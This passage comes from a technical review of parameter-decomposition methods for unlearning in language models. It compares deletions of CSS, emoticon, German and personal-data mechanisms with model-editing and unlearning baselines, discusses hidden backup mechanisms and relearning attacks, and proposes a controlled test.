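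Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore shortlisted subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely active on general Pile text, then read examples of where each one is active. One helps predict the hyphen after a keyword. It is sometimes active in HTML and Python files too, but only where they contain CSS snippets. Another helps predict units such as "px" and "em" after a number. A third is active on the indentation in CSS but not on the indentation in Python. They conjecture that such subcomponents respond both to the surface pattern and to the text being CSS.

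Deleting any one of these three components made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left its predictions on other languages essentially unchanged. The paper has no result for deleting the whole shortlist at once, so it isn't known how much of the model's CSS ability would remain or whether the combined side effects would stay small.

CSS is the clearest case of a forget mechanism that is only partly separable from the retain mechanisms. Whether deleting the separable part is enough depends on how the parts work together. If predicting "px" requires both a general subcomponent that recognises numbers and a specific one that supplies the unit, deleting the specific one is enough. But the general subcomponents may handle CSS fairly well by themselves, since CSS has braces and semicolons like many other languages. In that case, removing all of the model's CSS ability would harm its performance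 on the retain set. Leaving some of that ability need not count as a failure, because a model trained on everything except CSS would presumably have some of it too.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Bushnaq and colleagues tested an edit on their VPD decomposition of the same four-layer model. They wanted the model to predict "o" after the first character of any emoticon, so that every face would look surprised. This is difficult because characters such as ":" and "=" are also common outside emoticons, where the predictions should stay the same.

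Six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third MLP layer are active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one of them and changed its write vector:

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

Here û is the unit vector that makes "o" more likely, and α sets the strength. The sign is negative because this subcomponent reads a negative amount from emoticons.

Like a deletion, the edit does not change the matrix's output on tokens where V · x is zero. But if V · x is small but nonzero on unrelated text, a large α causes worse side effects than a deletion would.

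They compared this with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original matrix fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. They trained LoRA adapters for the same weight matrix on either 10 or 947 examples, each made up of the first character of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded "o" after that character and penalised changes to the predictions on the other tokens. The comparison looks at how likely the "o" becomes for a given amount of side effects:

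| Compared with | Side effects on the 20 tokens either side | Side effects on the whole dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | LoRA is better | The manual edit is better |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | LoRA is better | LoRA is better |

The manual edit therefore outperformed only a LoRA adapter trained on very little data, and only on text unlike the adapter's training examples. The edit itself required no training, but it relied on a decomposition that took 400,000 training steps. LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues found its training examples by searching for tokens where the chosen subcomponent is important. They measured success on the same kind of tokens, so the test doesn't cover any emoticons that the model handles with the other five subcomponents.

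Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked", since they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. They also call the investigation very preliminary, and this was the first interpretable editing technique they tried. There is one more layer between the edited matrix and the output, and they suggest that a write vector chosen to disturb that layer less might work better. They also propose training a LoRA adapter restricted to the read or write vectors of chosen subcomponents. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects as about as low as those of fine-tuning but acknowledges a remaining performance gap.

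### Suppressing German with one number

A Goodfire researcher later used the same decomposition for something closer to unlearning, in a hackathon project posted on a forum in 2026. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher trained only the strengths of chosen subcomponents:

W′ = W + (m − 1)UVᵀ

Setting m = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, setting m = 0 removes the subcomponent, and setting m to a negative value reverses the subcomponent's effect.

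The first attempt trained 16 such numbers, one for each of the subcomponents ranked as most German. When there was little German training text, this damaged English less than LoRA did. With more text, LoRA caught up and eventually did less damage. The researcher then read the subcomponents' automatically generated labels. Most mentioned foreign languages in general, and just one mentioned German alone, so the second attempt trained only that subcomponent's number.

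This worked better, raising the model's cross-entropy on German to 10.83 with about four tokens of German training text. The model would get the same score by giving equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Cross-entropy on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters on every matrix needed 32 German tokens for the same result. The researcher admits that this comparison is a kind of cheating, because the decomposition and the labels had already used plenty of German text.

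The side effects are more informative. The training mistakenly penalised damage only to English. The LoRA adapters and the 16-number edit often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. The one-number edit left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. A closer look showed that the subcomponent also responds to Italian, so its label was incomplete.

The choice of subcomponent seems to matter, not just the choice of matrix, because a LoRA adapter confined to the same matrix still caused large damage to the other languages. But nobody tested a LoRA adapter trained to preserve French and Spanish, which might also have avoided damaging them. The decomposition's advantage here is that it reduced the damage to abilities the researcher had forgotten to protect. This could be valuable in unlearning, where nobody can list everything the model should retain.

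One weakness of the experiment as a test of deletion is that m was negative in the better of the two solutions that training found, so the edit reversed the subcomponent instead of removing it, much like clamping a sparse autoencoder feature to a negative value. Chance-level performance was also an odd target, because a model that had never seen German would still guess some of the names and punctuation in a German text and so do better than chance. A model at chance level is probably being pushed towards wrong answers.

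### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition in their online announcement as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues' tests on larger models don't support this for VPD. They deleted the components for individual features and for sets of up to 50 features at once. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's deletions were 11.1 times as selective as deleting the same number of random components, while VPD's were 0.8 times as selective. Also training VPD to reproduce the edited matrix's own output raised its ratio only to 0.9.

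Cao and colleagues also deleted components of a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". One attention head in the mechanism attends to the repeated name, "John", so that later heads avoid copying it. ASPD found one component in this head's query matrix and one in its key matrix that together seemed responsible for this attention. Removing both from the weights substantially suppressed it. Removing another pair from an earlier head suppressed that head's attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same name.

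These deletions are good evidence that components can correspond to known mechanisms in a pretrained model. But the measured effect is a change in attention patterns, which does not show that the model has forgotten anything. The separation is also fairly coarse, because a component in the earlier head represents "a token after a name" in general. Deleting it could not remove the model's response to "John" alone.

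### Protecting other knowledge without a decomposition

Model editing, a neighbouring field, changes single facts with small, directly computed updates to the weights. This raises the question of why one would decompose a network if one can calculate an edit that leaves performance on the retain set unchanged.

ROME, an early method of this kind, treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the key k is the activation vector that reaches the matrix at the name of the fact's subject, and that the matrix returns the value Wk. To change a fact, ROME picks a new value v and adds a rank-one matrix that makes the output on k equal to v. The edit is a new subcomponent with k as its read vector and v − Wk as its write vector.

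Nothing in this update protects other facts whose keys overlap with k. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds that protection. It collects the keys of knowledge that should stay, and lets P be the projection onto the directions that none of these keys use (their null space). For a single edit, its solution comes to

Δ = (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk + λ)

where λ is a constant that limits the size of the edit. Every protected key is at right angles to Pk, so the output on it stays exactly the same. This is the condition V · x = 0 from the discussion of safe removals.

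In the two-by-two example, the method finds the right deletion without any decomposition. If the retain input (0.5, −0.5) is protected, the forget input (0.5, 0.5) is the key, and v and λ are zero, then Δ reads along (1, 1) and writes −(1, 2), which exactly subtracts the forget term. But the method shares a weakness with tPD. If the only forget example is (0.8, 0.2), Δ reads along (1, 1) and writes −(2.2, 2.6). This is the same as deleting the merged subcomponent in the previous section, and it gives the same wrong output on a rewording of the example.

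The edit moves the output on k only a fraction kᵀPk / (kᵀPk + λ) of the way to v, and this fraction shrinks as forget and retain examples share more directions. With λ = 10, a common setting, the fraction is 90% when kᵀPk is 90 and 50% when it is 10. If k lies entirely in the span of the protected keys, Pk is zero and no edit is possible. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also warns that the projection can limit how well an edit works when its key shares a large component with existing keys.

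*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the true null space is usually empty in real models, because the protected keys use every direction at least slightly. Practical versions therefore treat directions below a threshold as unused, so each edit leaks a little into the protected knowledge. Over 2,000 edits, the paper found that the leakage from AlphaEdit kept growing and was often larger than the leakage from an older method without the projection.

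Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments and extended them to other models. They made 2,000 edits to each model, replacing true facts with false ones, and tested prompts about closely related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same:

| Model | Edits where the model prefers the new answer | Score on related subjects before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
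| GPT-J | 99.8% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

The edits nearly always succeeded, but knowledge of related subjects fell by 8 to 25 points. This loss was spread over 2,000 edits, so the average edit did very little harm. When Suresh and Hariharan continued editing, performance declined after about 5,000 edits. BetaEdit penalises leakage directly and protects earlier edits, and Liu and colleagues report that it remains effective after 10,000 edits.

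However, model editing and unlearning are different tasks. An edit only has to make the model give the new answer, and it can do this by changing weights that never stored the old fact. In GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith switched off the whole MLP layer where editing the "Kobe Bryant" fact worked best, and the model could still predict "basketball". An edit there would have overridden the fact without changing the weights that hold it.

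Unlearning methods can use a similar protection. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a low-rank change to the weights while keeping it away from the directions that the model uses on the retain set. Its best version lowered average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6% to 35.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Vigouroux and Sharkey argue that parameter decomposition requires fewer assumptions than model editing. With an editing method, the user typically has to specify which fact to change, and many methods assume that facts are stored in particular MLP layers. tPD needs only a set of inputs and can find the relevant parts in any matrix. Both still rely on a sample of what to preserve. No experiment with parameter components has compared them with null-space editing on the same task, so it is unclear whether the decomposition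 makes an edit safer.

### A split that needs no training

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose a rival way to split the weights, which takes a single formula. They run the model on a forget set and a retain set and record the activations that enter each matrix. Let Σ⁺ be the sum of xxᵀ over the forget activations and Σ⁻ the same sum over the retain activations. The part of W that belongs to the forget set is then

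W⁺ = W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where † is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works for matrices without one. To unlearn, they subtract αW⁺, with α setting the strength.

W⁺ includes all of W's response to directions that only the forget set uses, and none of its response to directions that only the retain set uses. When both sets use a direction, W⁺ includes a proportional share. For example, if the forget activations account for three quarters of the squared activity along a direction that is uncorrelated with the others, W⁺ includes three quarters of W's response to it.

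With the forget input (0.5, 0.5) and the retain input (0.5, −0.5), the formula also gives exactly the forget term. With a second retain input, (0.65, −0.35), it gives a compromise. Subtracting W⁺ removes about 96% of the forget output and shifts each retain output by about 14% of (1, 2). Deleting the true forget term would remove all of the forget output and leave the first retain output unchanged, but shift the second by 30% of (1, 2). Subtracting W⁺ gives the smaller total squared error, which is what the formula minimises.

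Unlike parameter decomposition, this method has results on a standard unlearning benchmark. Kwon and colleagues tested it on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a forget set of 10% of the data. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AltPO (trains the model to prefer other answers) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
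| RMU | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI Engram | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| UCE (a similar formula) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The privacy score measures how hard it is to distinguish the edited model from one that never saw the forget set, based on the two models' confidence on the forget examples. AI Engram forgets well by the other measures but does poorly on this one. It takes about two minutes, while the training-based methods take tens of minutes or longer. The good result depends on using a different α for each matrix. With the same α for every matrix, the overall score was 0.70.

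Most of the effect came from the query and key matrices in attention and the "gate" matrix in the MLP layers. Editing only these gave the same overall score as editing all the matrices, while editing only the others gave 0.24. Methods like ROME look for facts elsewhere, in the second MLP matrix.

Kwon and colleagues also tested what happens when the two sets resemble each other, using an image classifier with 100 classes in 20 groups. Removing one class, such as maple trees, lowered accuracy on other classes in the same group by 0.80 percentage points on average and hardly affected classes in other groups. The drop in accuracy increased smoothly with the similarity between classes.

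This is encouraging, but W⁺ isn't a mechanism in the sense of parameter decomposition. It includes whatever the forget activations use, in proportion to how much they use it, even if that is general machinery. Because it sums activity over all examples, it gives little protection to a direction that matters to only a few retain examples. It is also computed separately for each matrix, without accounting for what later layers do with the output. Parameter decomposition trains on the model's final output, so it can in principle account for a change being harmless because a later ReLU blocks it. It isn't known whether this makes its deletions better in practice, since the two methods have never been run on the same task.

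### No results on unlearning benchmarks

No published work appears to have tested APD, SPD, VPD or tPD on TOFU, WMDP or any similar unlearning benchmark. Model size is probably one reason. A model with 67 million parameters can't be expected to answer WMDP's questions about virology or hacking, so there is no such knowledge to remove.

TOFU would be easier, because it comes with its own training data. Someone could train the 12-layer model on its invented authors, then run tPD with the forget authors as the target data and the retain authors added to the non-target data. Because the two groups are so alike, this would be a much harder test of separation than random Pile text. It would also allow the deletions to be compared with other methods, since a divergence below 0.01 on ordinary text can't be compared with a TOFU score.

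## Whether the deleted knowledge is gone

After a few subcomponents are deleted, the 12-layer model no longer completes "import numpy as" with "np", and its predictions on other text hardly change. That alone doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because the weights may contain a second mechanism for the same answer. An early layer may also still produce the answer while a later one blocks it, in which case a small change to the weights could bring it back.

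### Two mechanisms for one answer

Parameter decomposition explains each output with as few components as possible. This is a problem when a model has two mechanisms that do the same job. Suppose each adds 10 to the score of the right token, and the only other token has a score of 0. With both mechanisms, the right token gets almost all the probability. With one, it still gets 99.995%, and the KL divergence from the output with both is about 0.00005. With neither, each token gets 50%, and the divergence is 0.69.

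A decomposition can therefore rate the first mechanism as needed and the second as unneeded, and if the first were deleted, the model would still produce the answer through the second. Adversarial ablation doesn't reveal this mistake because the adversary can weaken only the unneeded parts, and weakening the second mechanism doesn't change the answer while the first is fully on.

Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that such hidden copies could compromise unlearning. They add that the problem may be worse for tPD than for a full decomposition, because whatever tPD leaves out ends up in the Delta component, which nobody inspects.

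Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a test that compares the effect of deleting a subcomponent in the full model and in the bare circuit, which consists of only the active subcomponents, without Delta. If Delta contains a second copy, the deletion should have little effect in the full model and a large effect in the bare circuit. In the example, deleting the first mechanism raises the divergence by 0.00005 in the full model and by 0.69 in the bare circuit. They flag a subcomponent if the rise is below 0.1 in the full model and above 0.2 in the bare circuit.

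The test works only if deleting a subcomponent measurably harms the bare circuit and the hidden copy makes up for the loss almost completely in the full model. Once a deletion disrupts the full model, the two divergences are no longer comparable. On the "numpy" prompt, many deletions did more harm in the full model than in the bare circuit. Few subcomponents meet both conditions, so the test can reveal hidden copies but can't rule them out.

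As a check, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network that was certain to contain two copies of the same mechanism. Its input is a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and it has to output the same number. It has two attention layers, and during training they randomly switched off one or the other, but never both, so each layer had to learn the whole task. The final matrix, which comes after both layers, has no second copy.

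tPD missed many of the copying subcomponents in this network, and the test flagged their counterparts. In the CSS decomposition, the test gave some signs of missed mechanisms. In the numpy/pandas decomposition of the 12-layer model, it gave none. Vigouroux and Sharkey call all this preliminary.

For numpy and pandas, the deletion itself is better evidence than the test. Delta was still in place when the model stopped predicting "np", so nothing in Delta could produce "np" on that prompt. But the same prompt was used to find the subcomponents. A mechanism that links numpy to "np" in other contexts, such as a sentence about how programmers abbreviate library names, could have survived.

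### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy also occurs in models that weren't trained to have it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) return to a circuit in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The circuit predicts "Mary" as the recipient when John gives someone a drink, and three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. "Mary" originally leads "John" by 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate.

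Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part in every measurement of that part in the intact model. So they ablate the main heads first, then rank the remaining heads by how much their importance increases. This ranking has an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model. AUC is the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

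Causal importance probably has the same blind spot, because it comes from ablating only parts that the input doesn't need. The same remedy should work here. After deleting the forget subcomponents, one could measure which remaining parts, including pieces of Delta, have become more important on the forget set.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many supposed backups are counterweights, which push against a signal whenever it is present. If a mechanism adds 10 to an answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 4 in response, deleting the mechanism also removes the counterweight's effect. The lead therefore falls by only 6, even though no second copy of the mechanism exists.

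The researchers tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements as true or false. As they weakened the main signal step by step, the responses changed linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then jump. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 52 counteracted it and 16 reinforced it. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also counteracted the main signal. For unlearning, whether a component is called a backup or a counterweight matters less than whether the model can still produce the answer. In GPT-2 small, some other part of the model still writes "Mary" after the three main heads are removed, so deleting those heads would not have removed the answer.

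Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models that tell living things from lifeless ones. After removing each circuit, the researchers ran the same search on the rest of the model and found almost nothing that could do the job. This rules out a strong, compact backup of the kind the search can find.

### Writing personal data into known weights

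Testing a model's answers can't show whether an edit changed the weights that stored them. Boglioni and colleagues can check this in their testbed, LACUNA, because they gave each of six groups of invented people its own random 5% of the weights. The testbed consists of two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers continued pretraining both models on ordinary text mixed with texts about these 1,200 people, including their email addresses and driver's license numbers. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise the data well enough to be useful.

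Boglioni and colleagues measure localisation precision by scoring each weight after unlearning, for example by how much it changed or how far it moved back towards its value before the personal data was added. The precision is again an AUC, here the chance that a random weight from the forget groups' share scores higher than a random weight from outside it. They tried several scores and reported the best one for each method.

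They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit is the null-space method from model editing. MemFlex uses gradients to find the modules where the forget and retain sets differ most and updates only those. SimNPO trains the model to make the old answers less likely. For comparison, an "oracle" combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and may change only the weights that really hold the forget data. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were:

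| Method | Localisation precision | Forget tokens still correct | Retain tokens still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The existing methods did no better with the other kinds of data or in the larger model, where their precision never exceeded 0.52. SimNPO therefore does quite well at unlearning while changing weights almost at random. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it also lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5.

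Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, who were in neither set, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 people from the forget set. A person counted as leaked if at least one of the 200 answers was right. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least.

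The link between precision and lasting removal is weaker for phone and license numbers. SimNPO resisted the attack on these as well as the oracle did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The oracle also has a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come only from being given the right weights. A fairer control would train only an equal number of wrong weights with the same objective. Lee and colleagues ran that control with whole columns and found no significant difference, but they measured forgetting and retention, not whether deleted knowledge resurfaced.

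### Could LACUNA score a rank-one component?

Nobody appears to have run a parameter decomposition on LACUNA, so we can only reason about how it would score. A rank-one edit is poorly suited to a mask of scattered weights. Subtracting UVᵀ changes the weight in row i and column j by UᵢVⱼ. To change one weight a lot, both Uᵢ and Vⱼ must be large, which also changes other weights in the same row and column.

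A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights, but U and V together have only 4,096 numbers. The mask for the three forget groups covers a random 15% of the weights. By a rough calculation, even the rank-one matrix that best fits this mask would score only about 0.53, and a decomposition isn't given the mask.

A low score also wouldn't prove that the edit had failed. Suppose the personal data added 2 to one weight and nothing to its neighbour in the same row. On the forget input (0.5, 0.5), this adds 1 to the output. Deleting a subcomponent that contributes 1 to each weight removes exactly that amount, even though half of the deletion falls on the wrong weight. On (0.5, −0.5), the subcomponent contributes nothing to the output, so deleting it leaves the 1 added by the personal data. The score doesn't measure whether such remaining effects matter on real inputs.

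Masks made of whole neurons would suit rank-one components better than masks of scattered weights, since a neuron's row of W₁ is a rank-one piece. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised about equally well. They preferred scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. But a mask of whole neurons gives each group its own neurons, so deleting neurons would work as well as deleting components.

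One could test mechanisms that share neurons by storing each group's data in a low-rank change to the weights, with known read and write vectors that use the same neurons for every group. The true location would then be a vector in weight space, and the score could be its cosine similarity with the vector that the edit removes. If a group's change has a rank above one, the comparison should use the sum of the deleted subcomponents, because the way such a change splits into individual pieces is arbitrary.

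### Bringing suppressed answers back

A network can retain knowledge after training meant to remove it, even without a second copy. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows this in a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four dimensions and reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis, so deleting B's direction would delete A as well. The researchers trained the output layer to stop reporting B. B's output dropped almost to zero, and the AUC for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring a single number, the original constant offset of B's output, brought the AUC back to 0.820.

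Replacing B's hidden score with its absolute value raised the output, but the output was higher for inputs that contained only A than for inputs that contained only B. An attack on an unlearned model therefore has to recover the right answers, not just answers of the right kind. When the suppression could also change the first layer, restoring the offset no longer helped, although more flexible detectors still found traces of B.

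The usual way to look for such remnants in language models is relearning, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model briefly and checking what returns. Fine-tuning on all the forgotten facts would teach them again, so *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) fine-tuned on some of them and tested others that nobody could guess from the first set. With the unlearning methods of the time, this recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that changing the prompt alone, through simple rewordings or five example questions, could raise accuracy more than ten-fold. Training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the accuracy from before unlearning.

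Unlearning seems to remove a model's ability to recite a text before it removes the facts in that text. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moves a model's weights gradually from their original values to their unlearned ones, and the model loses the ability to recite first. Small, structured edits don't prevent relearning by themselves. *BLADE* (2026) erases knowledge with low-rank changes to the weights and is still vulnerable to it, although the relearning attack trained on the forget set itself.

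### What ordinary unlearning leaves behind

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this fragility. A language model's activations on the forget set vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning caused little change along the minor directions, but that change was harder to reverse.

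Their simplified analysis gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ² as roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. They combined this with CIR, an older technique that removes dominant directions from each training update, and with two basic methods: RMU, and "MLP breaking", which turns the MLP outputs away from their original directions. In each case they unlearned all the cybersecurity questions in a version of WMDP, fine-tuned on 80% of them and tested the other 20%. The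 original model scored 57.6%, and guessing gives 25%:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor directions | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR, minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting the minor directions had almost no effect with RMU alone and clearly helped only when combined with CIR. The last method kept MMLU within half a point of the original model's score, so strong resistance to relearning is possible without badly damaging the model.

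In parameter decomposition, a subcomponent can read along any direction, dominant or minor, and deleting it removes that part of the matrix outright. But the importance penalty favours leaving out whatever affects the output only slightly, which probably includes much of what a model does along minor directions. In VPD's decomposition of the four-layer model, the parts rated as unneeded still improved the predictions when taken together. A deletion would leave such parts in place, and relearning might build on them.

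Deleted knowledge may also remain in the embedding matrix, which turns each token into its starting vector. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed topics such as Harry Potter from two models and then fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about the topic. With earlier methods, which edit only the MLP layers, Llama's accuracy on the topic returned to between 70% and 76%. When they also removed the topic from the embeddings of related tokens, their best method limited it to 35%. VPD did not decompose the embedding matrix, so deleting VPD's subcomponents cannot remove anything stored there.

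No published experiment appears to have tested relearning in a model after deleting parameter components from it. The "np" and "pd" deletions would be a poor first test because they involve only two forgotten completions. If an attacker fine-tuned the model on one, only the other would be left to test for recovery.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test of parameter decomposition would start with facts stored in a known location. LACUNA's smaller model has about 12 times as many parameters as the 12-layer model, the largest that anyone has decomposed with tPD, so it would be easier to put the facts into the 12-layer model than to apply tPD to LACUNA's. A small model memorises less, so the test would need fewer invented people and more repetition of the facts about them.

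Researchers should put the facts to forget and the facts to keep into a model through known low-rank weight changes that share neurons. They should train a second model in the same way on everything except the forget set. They would then use tPD to search for the forget mechanism in the first model, without using its known location, and delete what tPD finds.

The questions about the forget set need more variety than a few paraphrases. Suslik and colleagues found that after RMU, one of their models, Gemma, correctly answered only 7.3% of open questions about an erased topic, but 43.4% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. Shah and colleagues reworded prompts to mention more of the people and things connected with a fact, without changing what the prompts asked. This raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% after one unlearning method, but lowered it from 13% to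 4% after another. A single style of rewording could therefore make either method look better than it is.

The retain questions should include close neighbours of the forgotten facts, such as other details about the same people, and questions about other people whose data is similar in form. The second kind tests for a failure seen in LACUNA, where AlphaEdit couldn't separate forget questions from retain questions with the same format because their activations overlapped too much.

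To test relearning, the researchers would delete the components for all the forget facts, fine-tune the model on most of these facts, and test it on the rest. The model that never saw the forget set should go through the same fine-tuning, because some improvement comes from learning what kind of answer the questions require. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses this comparison, and its best method stayed close to such a model throughout relearning, so this demanding standard is achievable.

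The speed of relearning is harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned networks so that they lost some rules of an artificial grammar, then trained them on the full grammar again. Soon after the loss, most of the rules came back faster than a new network learns them, which suggests they were still there. But the lowest-level rules always came back more slowly than a new network learns them, because training first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning can therefore result from suppression as well as removal.

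The test also needs other edits for comparison: deleting random components of the same size, an AlphaEdit-style edit, and subtracting the planted change itself, which shows the best possible result. It should also include some facts that the model learned in ordinary pretraining, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust than it is when the facts come from later fine-tuning. A planted low-rank change might have the same effect.

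If the deleted components closely match the planted change, and the deleted facts stay as hard to recover as in the model that never saw them, the decomposition has isolated the forget mechanism. If the match is close but the facts are easier to recover than in that model, that would suggest a second copy formed outside the planted change. If the facts stay hard to recover even though the match is poor, the deletion may still be good enough for unlearning, but the deleted components would not be the mechanism that stored the facts.
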